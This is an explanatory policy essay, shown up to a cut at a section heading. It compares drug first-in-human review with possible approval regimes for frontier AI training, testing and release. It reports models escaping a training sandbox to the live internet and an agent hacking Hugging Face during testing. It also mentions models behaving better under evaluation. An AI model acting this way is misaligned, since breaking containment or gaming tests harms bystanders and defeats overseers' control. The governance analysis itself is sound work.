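# Could first-in-human trial review govern risky experiments on advanced AI?

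## What first-in-human review is, and which AI experiments are in question

A first-in-human trial is the first study of a new drug or other intervention in people. Independent bodies review the plan before anyone receives a dose. Researchers then raise the dose in small steps, follow rules written in advance for when to stop, and monitor participants afterwards. Could the same practices govern risky experiments on advanced AI, as several proposals for medical-style approval assume?

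### One drug through US review

A company that wants to test a new drug on people (the "sponsor" in US regulation) starts by testing it on cells and animals. These studies give a first estimate of how the body absorbs and clears the drug, which organs it damages and at what dose. The sponsor also works out how to manufacture the drug consistently and writes a protocol, the detailed plan of the trial. At this point, only the sponsor decides whether to go on.

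The sponsor then sends the data and the protocol to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as an investigational new drug application. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect thirty days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency clears the study earlier or imposes a clinical hold, an order that stops the study. The application can therefore take effect without the FDA's explicit approval.

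The FDA can also place a hold on a trial that is already running. In *New drug antibiotic and biologic drug product regulations part 3*, the agency responds to a commenter who wanted most holds to take effect only after the sponsor had exhausted its appeals, up to a formal hearing. The FDA says that reviewers have little time to decide whether a study should begin or continue, and that it designed the procedure around that constraint.

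The FDA's silence is not enough by itself for a trial to start, because the sponsor must also comply with separate rules on review boards and consent. A review board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in US human research, is a committee that must approve a study before it starts. It can approve the protocol, demand changes or reject it, and it can later suspend a study it has approved. FDA reviewers ask whether the laboratory and animal data support the proposed dose and design. The board asks whether the risks to participants are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and knowledge, whether the investigators choose participants fairly, and whether the consent form contains the information participants need. Either the FDA or the board can block the trial alone. A hospital or university can refuse to host a study that its board has approved, but it cannot approve one that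 the board has rejected.

Other countries divide the review differently. In Australia, the regulator can leave much of the judgment to ethics committees with enough staff to assess both the science and the ethics, according to *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States*, the Reagan-Udall Foundation's account of a 2026 roundtable. The foundation is a nonprofit that Congress created to support the FDA. In the European Union, the sponsor files a single application, and each member state where the trial will run issues one decision covering both the scientific and the ethical assessment.

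Once both conditions are met, the investigators can approach volunteers. They explain the trial's purpose, procedures and foreseeable risks, as well as the alternatives to taking part, and each volunteer decides whether to sign the consent form. Participants can end their own exposure by withdrawing at any time without penalty, but they cannot end the trial.

Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers. The first of them receive a dose well below the level that harmed animals, and the investigators raise it for later groups only after looking at the results so far. The investigators report serious reactions to the sponsor. If a serious reaction is also unexpected and the sponsor suspects the drug caused it, the sponsor must report it to the FDA within fifteen days, or within seven if it is fatal or life-threatening. The investigator, the sponsor, the review board and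 the FDA can each halt the trial at this stage. Some trials, mostly larger and later ones, also have an independent monitoring committee that sees the data as they accumulate and can recommend stopping.

Phase 2 tests the drug in up to a few hundred patients to see whether it works. Phase 3 may enrol several thousand, to measure the benefit and catch less common harms. The same people can halt these trials, but many drugs are dropped at this stage because they do not work well enough for the sponsor to continue. According to the Reagan-Udall Foundation, from 2014 to 2021, 63% of drugs moved from phase 1 to phase 2, 31% from phase 2 to phase 3, and 58% from phase 3 to an application for marketing approval. Together, these rates mean that about one in nine drugs that entered phase 1 reached an application. Getting from the first human dose to that application takes nine years on average.

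At the marketing stage, silence no longer counts as permission, and the sponsor may not sell the drug until the FDA approves it. The agency can refuse or ask for more trials. This makes the whole sequence a form of approval regulation, which requires testing and lets a regulator forbid the next step based on the results. After approval, manufacturers must still report adverse reactions, and the FDA can require new studies, change the warnings on the label or withdraw its approval.

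### Who counts as a human subject

Review boards exist to protect the people in a study, so their remit depends on who those people are. In the United States the main definition is in the Common Rule, the human-research policy that many federal departments share; the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has it at section 46.102 of title 45 of the federal regulations. In HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a human subject is "a living individual about whom an investigator" conducting research does one of two things:

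- obtains information or biological samples through intervention or interaction with the person, and uses, studies or analyses them; or
- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information or identifiable samples.

"Intervention" includes physical procedures such as drawing blood, and also manipulations of a person or their environment for research purposes.

Suppose that an AI developer tests whether a model can break into computer networks, and the model gets out of the test and shuts down a hospital's computers. The hospital's patients would be harmed, but they would not be human subjects, because the definition covers only the people researchers study, and these researchers were studying the model.

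Some AI experiments do have human subjects. A researcher might recruit people without laboratory training and measure whether a model helps them carry out biological procedures, or test whether conversations with a model change voters' minds. A review board could examine either study as usual. Training data is a harder case. A developer that trained a model on identifiable medical records might fall under the second part of the definition, since the rule gives medical records as an example of private information. But the board would then be concerned with the people in the records, and would have no particular reason to ask whether the finished model could attack a power grid.

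The Common Rule also applies only to research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, and that the department has taken steps to bring under the rule. It would not usually cover a company training a model with its own money. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge, so a developer could argue that it was building a product instead. A department head can extend the rule to other activities, but only ones the department already conducts, supports or regulates.

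The FDA's own rules cover privately funded drug trials, but they also require human subjects. The FDA definition of research, reproduced in Marshall University's guide to the regulations, requires an experiment with a test article (the product under study) and at least one human subject. As both sets of rules are worded, existing boards therefore have no authority over most experiments on AI models. Even when a study has human subjects, a board should not consider the wider social effects of the resulting knowledge when it assesses risk.

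### Four kinds of AI experiment

The experiments in question involve frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People outside the experiment, here called non-participants or bystanders, could be harmed during any of four activities. First exposure is the first moment at which an experiment can harm a bystander, and it matters a good deal which activity brings it about.

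**A training run** is the computation that produces or alters a model. In the simplest kind, a program adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and the model takes no actions in the world. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, often by running code and using software tools, and the training program rewards success. Because the model acts during training, it can affect systems it was not meant to touch. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a case from September 2026 in which a model in training at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, exploited a faulty setting in the system that translates internet names into addresses and so reached the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and an employee began reviewing the alert three minutes later. According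 to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

**A dangerous-capability test** measures what a model could do in hostile hands, or on its own. The tester might ask it to take over a server or to solve the practical problems of growing a pathogen. Refusals would hide what the model can do, so developers remove them first. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on severe risks, testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, together with the best software tools available. The tested version can therefore be more dangerous than any version the public receives. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that acts through software with little supervision, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The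 hack happened during testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

**Internal deployment** is the use of a model by its developer's staff and systems, before or without public release. Employees may let the model read their messages, edit the company's code and operate its infrastructure. The model could then send sensitive information to an unauthorised destination, a danger OpenAI acknowledges in the policy statement that IT之家 summarises. If the information includes customers' data, the leak could harm people who may never have heard of the model.

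**Public release** gives outsiders access, either through a service the developer controls or through the model's published weights, the numbers that make it up. A developer can switch off a service but cannot recall weights that others have copied. The risk is mostly misuse. For example, a person with only basic technical training might use the model to make a known biological weapon, the case OpenAI uses to set its "High" threshold for biological risk.

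These activities overlap, because a developer tests a model several times during training and may train it again after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has three stages instead of the four listed here, combining training and testing under "research". The safeguards are isolated computing environments during research, tests of the model's behaviour and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against large-scale misuse after release. First exposure to a drug normally comes after laboratory and animal work, at a scheduled dose, but first exposure to an AI model can come unscheduled in the middle of the laboratory work, as the incidents of July and September 2026 showed.

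### Who decides today

For the most part, the developer decides. Twelve AI companies published frontier safety frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Such a framework describes which capabilities the company considers dangerous, how it will test for them, and what safeguards it will then apply. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, reports that shared features include a timetable for evaluations and a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready. The companies still write these frameworks themselves, although frontier AI laws have begun to build on them.

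OpenAI's framework shows how such a decision works. It tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities that could cause "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches the "High" threshold in any of these areas, the company must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. At the "Critical" threshold, the company must also have safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified them.

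An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and planned safeguards, then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates). Leadership makes the final decision, which a committee of the company's board oversees and the board can reverse. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, and can decide without the group's participation. Outside experts take part when OpenAI judges that a deployment warrants it and suitable experts are available.

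This looks a little like a sponsor, a review board and a regulator, except that OpenAI's leadership can overrule its advisory group's refusal, which a hospital cannot do to its review board. The framework also gives OpenAI an option that a drug sponsor lacks when a competitor runs a careless trial. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, OpenAI can adjust its own safeguards, provided that it admits the change publicly, judges that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival.

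Another weakness is that the framework's formal reviews come mainly before deployment. OpenAI may select an earlier checkpoint if it forecasts a severe risk during development, but below the Critical level a training run can otherwise begin without a decision by the advisory group. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sets a much lower threshold for harm of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. But it applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal models only in some cases where the risk comes from a model getting round human oversight. Neither document would have required an independent review before the experiments that went wrong in 2026.

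In 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It did so after the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a model called Astra might meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had met the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has also begun to ask for a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with stronger evidence about the model's behaviour throughout training. That would move some of the scrutiny earlier. These are real sacrifices for a company, and a careful drug sponsor would have done much the same. But a drug sponsor that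 chose to carry on would still face a review board and a regulator, while OpenAI would have faced mainly its own directors.

The internal arrangements can also change quickly, and outsiders may struggle to learn how. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. That same month, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks from its models, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A review board that oversees US drug trials has to register with the federal government, so at least its existence is on public record.

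## The case for borrowing medical approval, premise by premise

Several proposals would move part of this decision from the developer to an outside body, and most take the FDA as their model. They differ on whether research, training or release should need permission.

Proposals most often call for review before release. Andrew Tutt's article "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017) called for a federal agency to review algorithms before they reached the market. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reprints a passage in which Tutt compares complex drugs to algorithms whose workings outsiders cannot inspect, and says that such algorithms could cause crises like those the FDA has faced. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) quotes 2023 testimony by Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, who asked Congress for an FDA-like regime to evaluate large-scale deployment and weigh its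 risks against its benefits.

*Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, describes this idea in more detail, drawing on interviews with 20 experts. A developer would need approval just before making a model widely available, and a company building a product on the model would also need approval in critical or high-risk areas. Developers would have to notify the regulator of large training runs but would not need its permission. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, takes no position on whether to create a new agency, but finds that FDA-style review suits finished applications better than the general-purpose models they are built on.

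Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, proposes starting much earlier, with local committees that would review AI research projects before they began, as review boards do for studies on people. Her closest model is the biosafety committee, which decides how laboratories must contain hazardous biological material. Her committees would consider risks to people, animals, the environment and national security, including risks to bystanders. She sorts projects into four risk groups by how severe the harm could be and whether countermeasures exist. A classroom demonstration on a machine with no network connection would be exempt. A project that put a self-replicating system on a loosely controlled network would go to a federal committee as well as the local one.

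*Certified Safe* (2024) would require approval before training and again before release. It borrows mainly from the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft designs. A developer planning a training run above a large computation threshold would first need a Training Authorization, which would set out the model's details, a timetable, a forecast of its capabilities and the agreed security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for legal deployment, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. After training, the developer would run them, and the regulator would check the results and set the conditions of use. In 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". That could include training, although the tests he described came before deployment.

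### The shared argument

The FDA also inspects factories, regulates advertising and revises warning labels, so "an FDA for AI" could mean many things. Carpenter and Ezell focus on approval regulation, in which tests are compulsory and a regulator uses the results to decide whether all or part of a later activity can go ahead.

This definition excludes much existing and proposed AI regulation. The 2023 US executive order on AI made developers of some models report test results, but did not link the results to a veto. The definition also excludes licences that keep firms out of a market without requiring any experiments. Carpenter and Ezell argue that testing and the veto reinforce each other, because a regulator that must make a decision has a reason to specify the tests it needs and check that firms do them properly. Jordan's committees would fall partly outside the definition, since they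 would mostly judge plans before there were any results.

None of the proposals lays out the whole argument formally, but most of them depend on something like this:

1. The activity can do grave harm.
2. Tests can detect the danger before many people are exposed to it.
3. The developer has reason to test too little.
4. An outside body with a veto corrects this.
5. That body can identify what it is regulating, and who made it.

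If all five premises hold, the developer should need permission to proceed, and that permission should depend on the tests. But a premise can hold for releasing a model and not for training one, so the argument may support requiring approval for only some activities.

### Could the harm be grave, and would tests reveal it?

The experts interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute considered general-purpose models at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, more novel, and potentially as dangerous. In the same paper, the institute acknowledges that the exact risks are unclear and that risk models are poor or non-existent. A critic could therefore object that the case for approval depends on imagined disasters. Carpenter and Ezell partly agree. They argue that an exercise ending in the destruction of the world does not by itself justify the most restrictive rule, and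 that the exercise should also account for how people would respond.

But the first premise is only that the activity *can* do grave harm. The FDA makes companies test every new drug because nobody knows in advance which ones are poisonous. The evidence has also changed since these proposals appeared, at least in cybersecurity, where OpenAI has said that one of its models met the company's Critical threshold.

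Deciding which projects the premise covers is harder. Jordan's second-lowest risk group includes autocorrect programs that weaken people's grammar, and she would require a committee's approval before proof-of-concept tests in that group, so a committee could delay work on an autocorrect program. *Certified Safe* would use a computing threshold to exclude harmless models, and gives as an example the 2023 executive order's figure of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations during training. Operations are easy to count but are only a rough guide to danger. The AI Now Institute objects that the danger also depends on where people use a system, and points out that this threshold excluded every model then in operation.

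The second premise is much weaker. According to Carpenter and Ezell, drug testers usually know what can go wrong and where to look. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have spent decades measuring liver damage and estimating how likely it is. Trials also enrol enough people for ordinary statistical methods to work.

AI developers have no comparable record. Carpenter and Ezell describe two kinds of ignorance. Under Knightian uncertainty, a regulator can list the possible harms but cannot give them probabilities. Under deep ambiguity, it cannot even complete the list. Outside testers who attack a model to find its flaws tend to look for scenarios someone has already thought of. Financial regulators had this problem before 2008, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI tests can also mislead if the model saw the questions in training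 or behaves better during tests than in use.

One reply is that testers can usefully ask much narrower questions. They can find out whether a model is able to take over a server, even if they cannot estimate how likely someone is to use that ability against a hospital. Drug regulators accept a similar substitution when they approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. Carpenter and Ezell note that in some areas of medicine most or all new drugs are now approved on such stand-in measures, although experts still argue about the practice. A dangerous capability could stand in for harm in the same way, but AI researchers have few cases of serious harm with which to check the link, whereas cancer researchers have patients' records.

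Another reply is that good tests may come only after a regulator demands them. The AI Now Institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The Ada Lovelace Institute would therefore start with disclosure and exploratory evidence, and set fixed pass marks once standards exist. This argument supports compulsory testing better than it supports an immediate veto, because a regulator that cannot interpret a result has little basis for refusing permission. A test showing that a model can break into networks is a clear reason to refuse, but a test that finds nothing doesn't show that the model is safe, because the testers may have looked in the wrong place.

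### Do developers test too little, and would a veto help?

In 1937 a chemist at the American firm S.E. Massengill made a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a drug for throat infections. The firm's laboratory checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

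*Certified Safe* recounts this episode to support the third premise. Massengill had a commercial reason to care about taste, since customers would notice it immediately. AI developers may neglect tests for similar reasons. They are racing one another, and *Certified Safe* argues that the rewards go to a few firms while the risks fall on everyone. Even a developer that isn't reckless can test too little if it considers only part of the harm a disaster would cause.

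Libertarian critics reply that lawsuits, legal duties of care and self-regulation can supply the missing incentive. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are some evidence for this, since no regulator ordered them. But a lawsuit deters a company only up to the amount it could pay. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that private insurance has similar limits, and that governments end up carrying the largest risks, as they did with nuclear waste and financial crises. Carpenter and Ezell add that approval already coexists with liability in many industries, so a government need not choose between them. The third premise is therefore most convincing for rare and very large harms to outsiders, and less so for everyday faults, because customers notice those and go elsewhere.

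Carpenter and Ezell also explain why the veto works on drug companies. An approval regulator usually demands more evidence than a firm would want for itself, so the firm runs more tests. Patents make the newest drugs the most profitable, so even a rich company expects to apply again and wants the regulator to trust it. The AI Now Institute finds that the FDA's leverage is greatest before a drug reaches the market and falls sharply afterwards. It says the largest technology companies often treat fines as a routine expense.

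The best-known case for the veto is the FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women. *Certified Safe* reports 17 abnormal births from the drug in the United States, while the Ada Lovelace Institute reports deformities in 20,000 children worldwide. One case cannot show that vetoes do more good than harm overall, since patients also lose out when a regulator delays a drug that works. Carpenter and Ezell decline to judge whether approval regulation is efficient even in medicine, so an AI proposal based on the FDA's success needs to argue for that success rather than assume it.

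The body that would hold the veto also raises doubts. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that around a quarter of FDA advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over a five-year period, and AI expertise may be even more concentrated in industry. Jordan warns that review committees can become rigid, fall under the influence of powerful interests or lack the power to enforce their decisions. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, critics quoted by the AI Now Institute, expect AI licensing to cause technological stagnation.

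The cost of approval would depend mostly on the tests. Carpenter and Ezell say the main expense of drug approval is the experiments beforehand, while the agency's decision costs comparatively little. A multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, which small drug companies struggle to afford. But *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models at over $100 million in 2024, and a developer that can afford this can probably afford extensive tests and may worry more about delay.

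A harder problem for the fourth premise is that a developer can profit from a model without selling it. A drug company earns almost nothing from a drug until the regulator approves it for sale, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model to write code and run experiments. A veto over release would not remove those gains, and might even encourage the developer to use the model more heavily inside the company. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, including internal deployment, as the first of its five main challenges.

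A national veto also has limited reach. When a country approves a bad drug, most of the victims are its own patients. Carpenter and Ezell describe the risks from AI models as potentially "diffusive and contagious", because a model built under lax rules can harm people under strict ones. They conclude that common international rules would matter more for AI than for medicine. The history of drug regulation gives some hope, since Europe's standards were looser than America's for many years but then moved towards them.

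### What would the regulator approve?

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) name six conditions that help drug approval work and compare them with the situation in AI.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear unit to regulate | The molecule, which the law itself helps to define | Models that developers and users can modify in many ways |
| Identifiable firms | High costs and patents make the developers well known | The original developers are known, but those who adapt and deploy their models may not be |
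| Ways to measure risk | Known side effects and large samples | Few agreed measures, and possibly harms that nobody has imagined |
| Visible testing | Companies register drugs under study, and hospitals and outside scientists take part | Companies hold the information and may not record all their tests |
| Visible development | Prescribers, insurers and drug enforcement agencies make secret sales difficult | Computing providers may notice large training runs, but could miss small or foreign ones |
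| A supportive industry | A manageable number of firms, with doctors who uphold professional standards | Few leading firms for now, and immature professional standards |

The medical column describes the usual case, but drug companies leave many post-approval studies unfinished. A basic difference, shown in the first row, is that a molecule stays the same from one patient to the next, while an AI model may change every week. Researchers can therefore combine a drug's results from thousands of people. An AI developer can fine-tune its model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, or add software that lets it browse the web and run programs. If ten companies each modify a model and one reports an accident, a regulator may not know whether the report applies to the other nine.

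Reviewers would have to decide which of these changes count as a new experiment. Counting every change would make it impossible to finish a training run, because training consists of changing the model. But if no change required a new review, a developer could win approval for a harmless chatbot and then connect it to a power station. The FDA lets some medical devices onto the market because they resemble an approved device. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes the result as "predicate creep", in which each device is similar to the last, but over several generations they drift away from the use that the agency originally approved. AI models could drift in the same way if developers compared each update only with the previous one.

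Medical research offers a better answer than medical marketing because a review board approves a particular drug, at particular doses, in particular people. Giving the same drug to children would need a new decision. In a passage that Jordan quotes, the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki on research ethics prohibits any amendment to a protocol without the review committee's approval.

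A reviewer of AI research could likewise approve an experiment instead of a model. The approval would cover the model, its tools, the networks it can reach, its safeguards, the number of copies and the people with access. A change would need a new review if it took the experiment outside the conditions that earlier tests covered. Fine-tuning a model to write more politely would usually not need one, but training it on virology or removing its refusals would. Giving it access to a company's servers would count as a new experiment even if its weights had not changed. Running one more copy on the same machines might make little difference, but a thousand copies working together could do things that one could not. Sending the weights to another company would always need a new review, since the original developer would no longer control how they were used.

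The reviewer could also approve a range of changes in advance. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that developers document the modifications they plan or can foresee, and a protocol could list them.

This works only while one organisation controls the experiment. Once a developer publishes the weights, other people can alter the model without seeking approval. Carpenter and Ezell consider requiring companies that deploy models to get approval as well, but those companies often have less expertise, money and information about how the model works. It is also unclear which companies the requirement would cover. The AI Now Institute points out that if the AI market includes every firm that builds an AI system for its own use, Walmart is an AI company. Requiring approval only when a company markets a model, as US drug law does for drugs, would cover fewer companies but could raise free-speech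 objections.

The fifth premise therefore holds best for training and testing at a few large developers, and gets weaker as a model spreads. This is a problem for the proposals that require approval only at release, when the unit becomes hardest to define.

### When does first exposure happen?

The Ada Lovelace Institute distinguishes between where a risk originates and where it proliferates, or spreads beyond control. In its example, criminals use a model to write code for stealing personal information. That risk may have originated in training, when the model learned to program, or after release, when the developer let it answer such requests. The institute puts its main approval just before release because that is the most obvious point at which risks can spread.

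Review before release is a reasonable way to prevent wide exposure, but first exposure can come earlier. The model that reached the live internet from an OpenAI training run in September 2026 would not yet have come up for such a review. Theft could also expose outsiders to a model that its developer never meant to release. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a failed drug sits on a shelf and poses little danger, whereas others could steal an abandoned model and use it. A model's weights amount to a single computer file. *Certified Safe* cites research by RAND, an American policy institute, which found that even heavy spending on security might not keep out the most capable states.

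Moving the approval to the start of training creates a different difficulty, because there is no model to test yet. A drug regulator deciding on a first human dose has animal data on the same molecule that people will take, whereas a regulator deciding on a training run would have results from earlier models and a forecast for the new one. *Certified Safe* relies on such forecasts, although it also warns that some abilities appear in sudden, unpredictable jumps. It recommends estimating a model's capabilities at checkpoints during training to learn how predictable its progress is. Until forecasts prove reliable, approval before training would have to depend mainly on containment, that is, on whether the experiment could affect anyone outside it if the model turned out more capable than its developer expected.

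The answer depends on what the model can do while it trains. While it is only learning to predict text, the main danger to outsiders is theft, so the reviewer should concentrate on security. The closest equivalent to the first human dose is letting the model run code on a machine with any possible route to other networks, because from then on the experiment itself can harm a bystander. This may happen during reinforcement learning, during a dangerous-capability test or on the first day of internal deployment, so a review meant to precede first exposure would have to come before whichever of these happened first.

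### Could the missing conditions develop?

Carpenter and Ezell say their analysis should not be read as "an impossibility result". They see two main obstacles: enforcing rigorous tests and restrictions on developers, and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Both could shrink as testing improves and governments learn from lighter rules, such as requirements to register models and report incidents.

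Drug regulation developed in this way. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but not block them beforehand. Vaccines were an exception, having faced something like an approval requirement since 1902. In the 1930s the government began reviewing drugs before they went on sale, but it didn't require proof that they worked until 1962. In the meantime, pharmacologists and statisticians developed much better ways to test drugs.

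This history supports starting with modest rules, but it also includes the sulfanilamide deaths that pushed Congress to act. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that gradual learning has a serious weakness when the worst outcomes may be hard to recover from, and that the most catastrophic risks may call for stricter rules from the start.

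## Independent review before an experiment begins

If an experiment needs permission before it can harm anyone outside it, somebody other than the developer must be able to withhold that permission. Hospitals, drug regulators and AI companies all call their reviewers independent, but a reviewer can be independent in one way and dependent in another. Five questions help to tell these apart:

- Who appoints the reviewers, and can the organisation under review reject them?
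- Who pays them, and could an unwelcome answer cost them future work?
- What may they see, and who decides?
- Can they refuse, so that the experiment doesn't start?
- Can they publish what they find without that organisation's permission?

A reviewer can pass one of these tests and fail the others. An unpaid professor who sees only the developer's summary has little evidence for judging the experiment. A well-informed reviewer who cannot refuse permission has to rely on persuasion or publicity, so the right to publish matters most for reviewers without a veto.

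### Hospital boards, commercial boards and the FDA

A hospital usually appoints its own review board and pays the board's staff. US rules require at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. The rules also bar members from voting on studies in which they have a conflicting interest. Most members can still be employees of the hospital, which gains money and prestige from research. This limits the board's independence, but its access to information and its power to refuse a study are much stronger. It reads the full protocol and the consent form, and an investigator who won't answer its questions doesn't get approval. It rarely publishes anything, so outsiders seldom learn why it rejected a study.

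Commercial review boards are companies that review studies for a fee. A sponsor running a trial at a hundred hospitals hires one board to cover most of them, which avoids a hundred separate reviews. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, these boards reviewed 48% of investigational drug research in 2021, up from 25% in 2012. They have the same power to reject a study as a hospital board, but the sponsor chooses and pays them. The fee doesn't normally depend on the decision, but a sponsor that dislikes the decision can take its next trial to a competitor.

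In 2009, GAO investigators invented a company and a surgical gel, then sent a trial protocol for the gel to three commercial review boards. Two rejected it, and the third, Coast IRB, approved it unanimously. Coast said it was the victim of a fraud, but after the FDA intervened, it stopped approving new studies and soon closed. The two rejections show that a board can turn away a paying customer. But a real sponsor would have needed only one approval, and it would not have had to tell Coast about the other two boards. The FDA had considered requiring sponsors to disclose earlier reviews but dropped the idea in 2006.

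One advantage of commercial boards over hospital boards is that they don't employ the investigators whose work they judge. They still have a conflict of interest because they want the sponsor's next contract, while a hospital board has one because its employer wants the research.

A sponsor cannot choose another regulator in place of the FDA. Government officials appoint the agency's reviewers, and ethics rules restrict their investments in the companies they regulate. Industry fees cover roughly two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs, which worries critics, but a sponsor pays nothing to apply to run a first human trial. When it later applies to sell the drug, it owes a fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. The agency can demand data, inspect trial sites and impose a clinical hold.

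The FDA publishes much of its reasoning after it approves a drug for sale, but it is far less open about early trials. It normally cannot even confirm that an application to begin human testing exists unless the sponsor has already disclosed it. Medical review before a trial therefore happens mostly in private and relies mainly on the power to refuse.

### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

Gene transfer was an exception for several decades. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people uninvolved in the research. That October the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. After an international meeting at Asilomar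 in California, NIH issued guidelines in 1976 that matched each type of experiment to a level of containment. The committee reviewed the experiments that seemed most dangerous or least familiar.

Institutions that received NIH money for this kind of research had to follow the guidelines. Companies that used only their own money could follow them voluntarily, and many did.

In the 1980s the committee began reviewing proposals to put new genes into patients. Scientists sat on it with lawyers, ethicists and other members of the public, and they discussed each protocol and could question the researchers in open meetings. NIH appointed and paid for the committee. The committee only gave advice, but at institutions covered by the guidelines a study needed the NIH director's approval, so a negative recommendation could stop it. In 1990, after a long review, doctors began the first approved gene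 therapy trial by treating a four-year-old girl with an inherited immune disorder.

By the mid-1990s many protocols resembled earlier ones, and researchers complained that the committee duplicated the FDA's work. In 1997 NIH gave up its power to approve individual protocols. The committee kept discussing novel protocols in public, but only the FDA and the local boards could still stop them.

Jesse Gelsinger joined a gene transfer trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. He was 18 and had a mild form of a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood, which he controlled with diet and drugs. The trial tested safety, and he did not expect it to cure him. In September researchers infused a modified cold virus carrying a working gene into the artery that supplies the liver. His immune system reacted severely, and he died four days later.

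The FDA found that his ammonia level before the infusion had been above the protocol's limit. The team had also failed to promptly report serious liver reactions in earlier participants, and the consent form did not mention monkeys that had died after high doses of a similar virus. James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, had founded the company Genovo and held shares in it. Genovo provided about a fifth of the institute's budget in return for commercial rights to its discoveries, and the university also owned shares. The university had reviewed this arrangement and allowed it with conditions. Wilson denied that money had influenced the trial, and in 2005 the researchers and their institutions settled with the government without admitting wrongdoing.

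The advisory committee reviewed the protocol in 1995, when its advice still led to a binding decision. Some members disliked the plan to infuse the virus straight into the liver's blood supply, and the researchers agreed to use a vein elsewhere in the body. The FDA later restored the liver route, reasoning that the virus would reach the liver anyway, and nobody told the committee. The experiment that killed Gelsinger therefore used the route that some members had opposed, though no one can know whether the other route would have saved him.

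NIH asked the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, whether this extra review was still worthwhile. In a 2014 report, the institute recommended keeping it only for exceptional protocols that other bodies could not adequately assess and that involved unfamiliar risks, for example because the delivery method was new to humans or the animal tests were of unknown value. NIH narrowed the committee's role in 2016 and ended protocol review in 2019. The committee has since been renamed and now advises on emerging technologies.

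This history supports having a specialist public committee while a technology is new, and shows how such a committee can become redundant. NIH was able to retire its committee because the FDA and local boards had learned the science and still held vetoes. But an AI committee would have no such bodies to back it up.

### What outside evaluators of AI usually get

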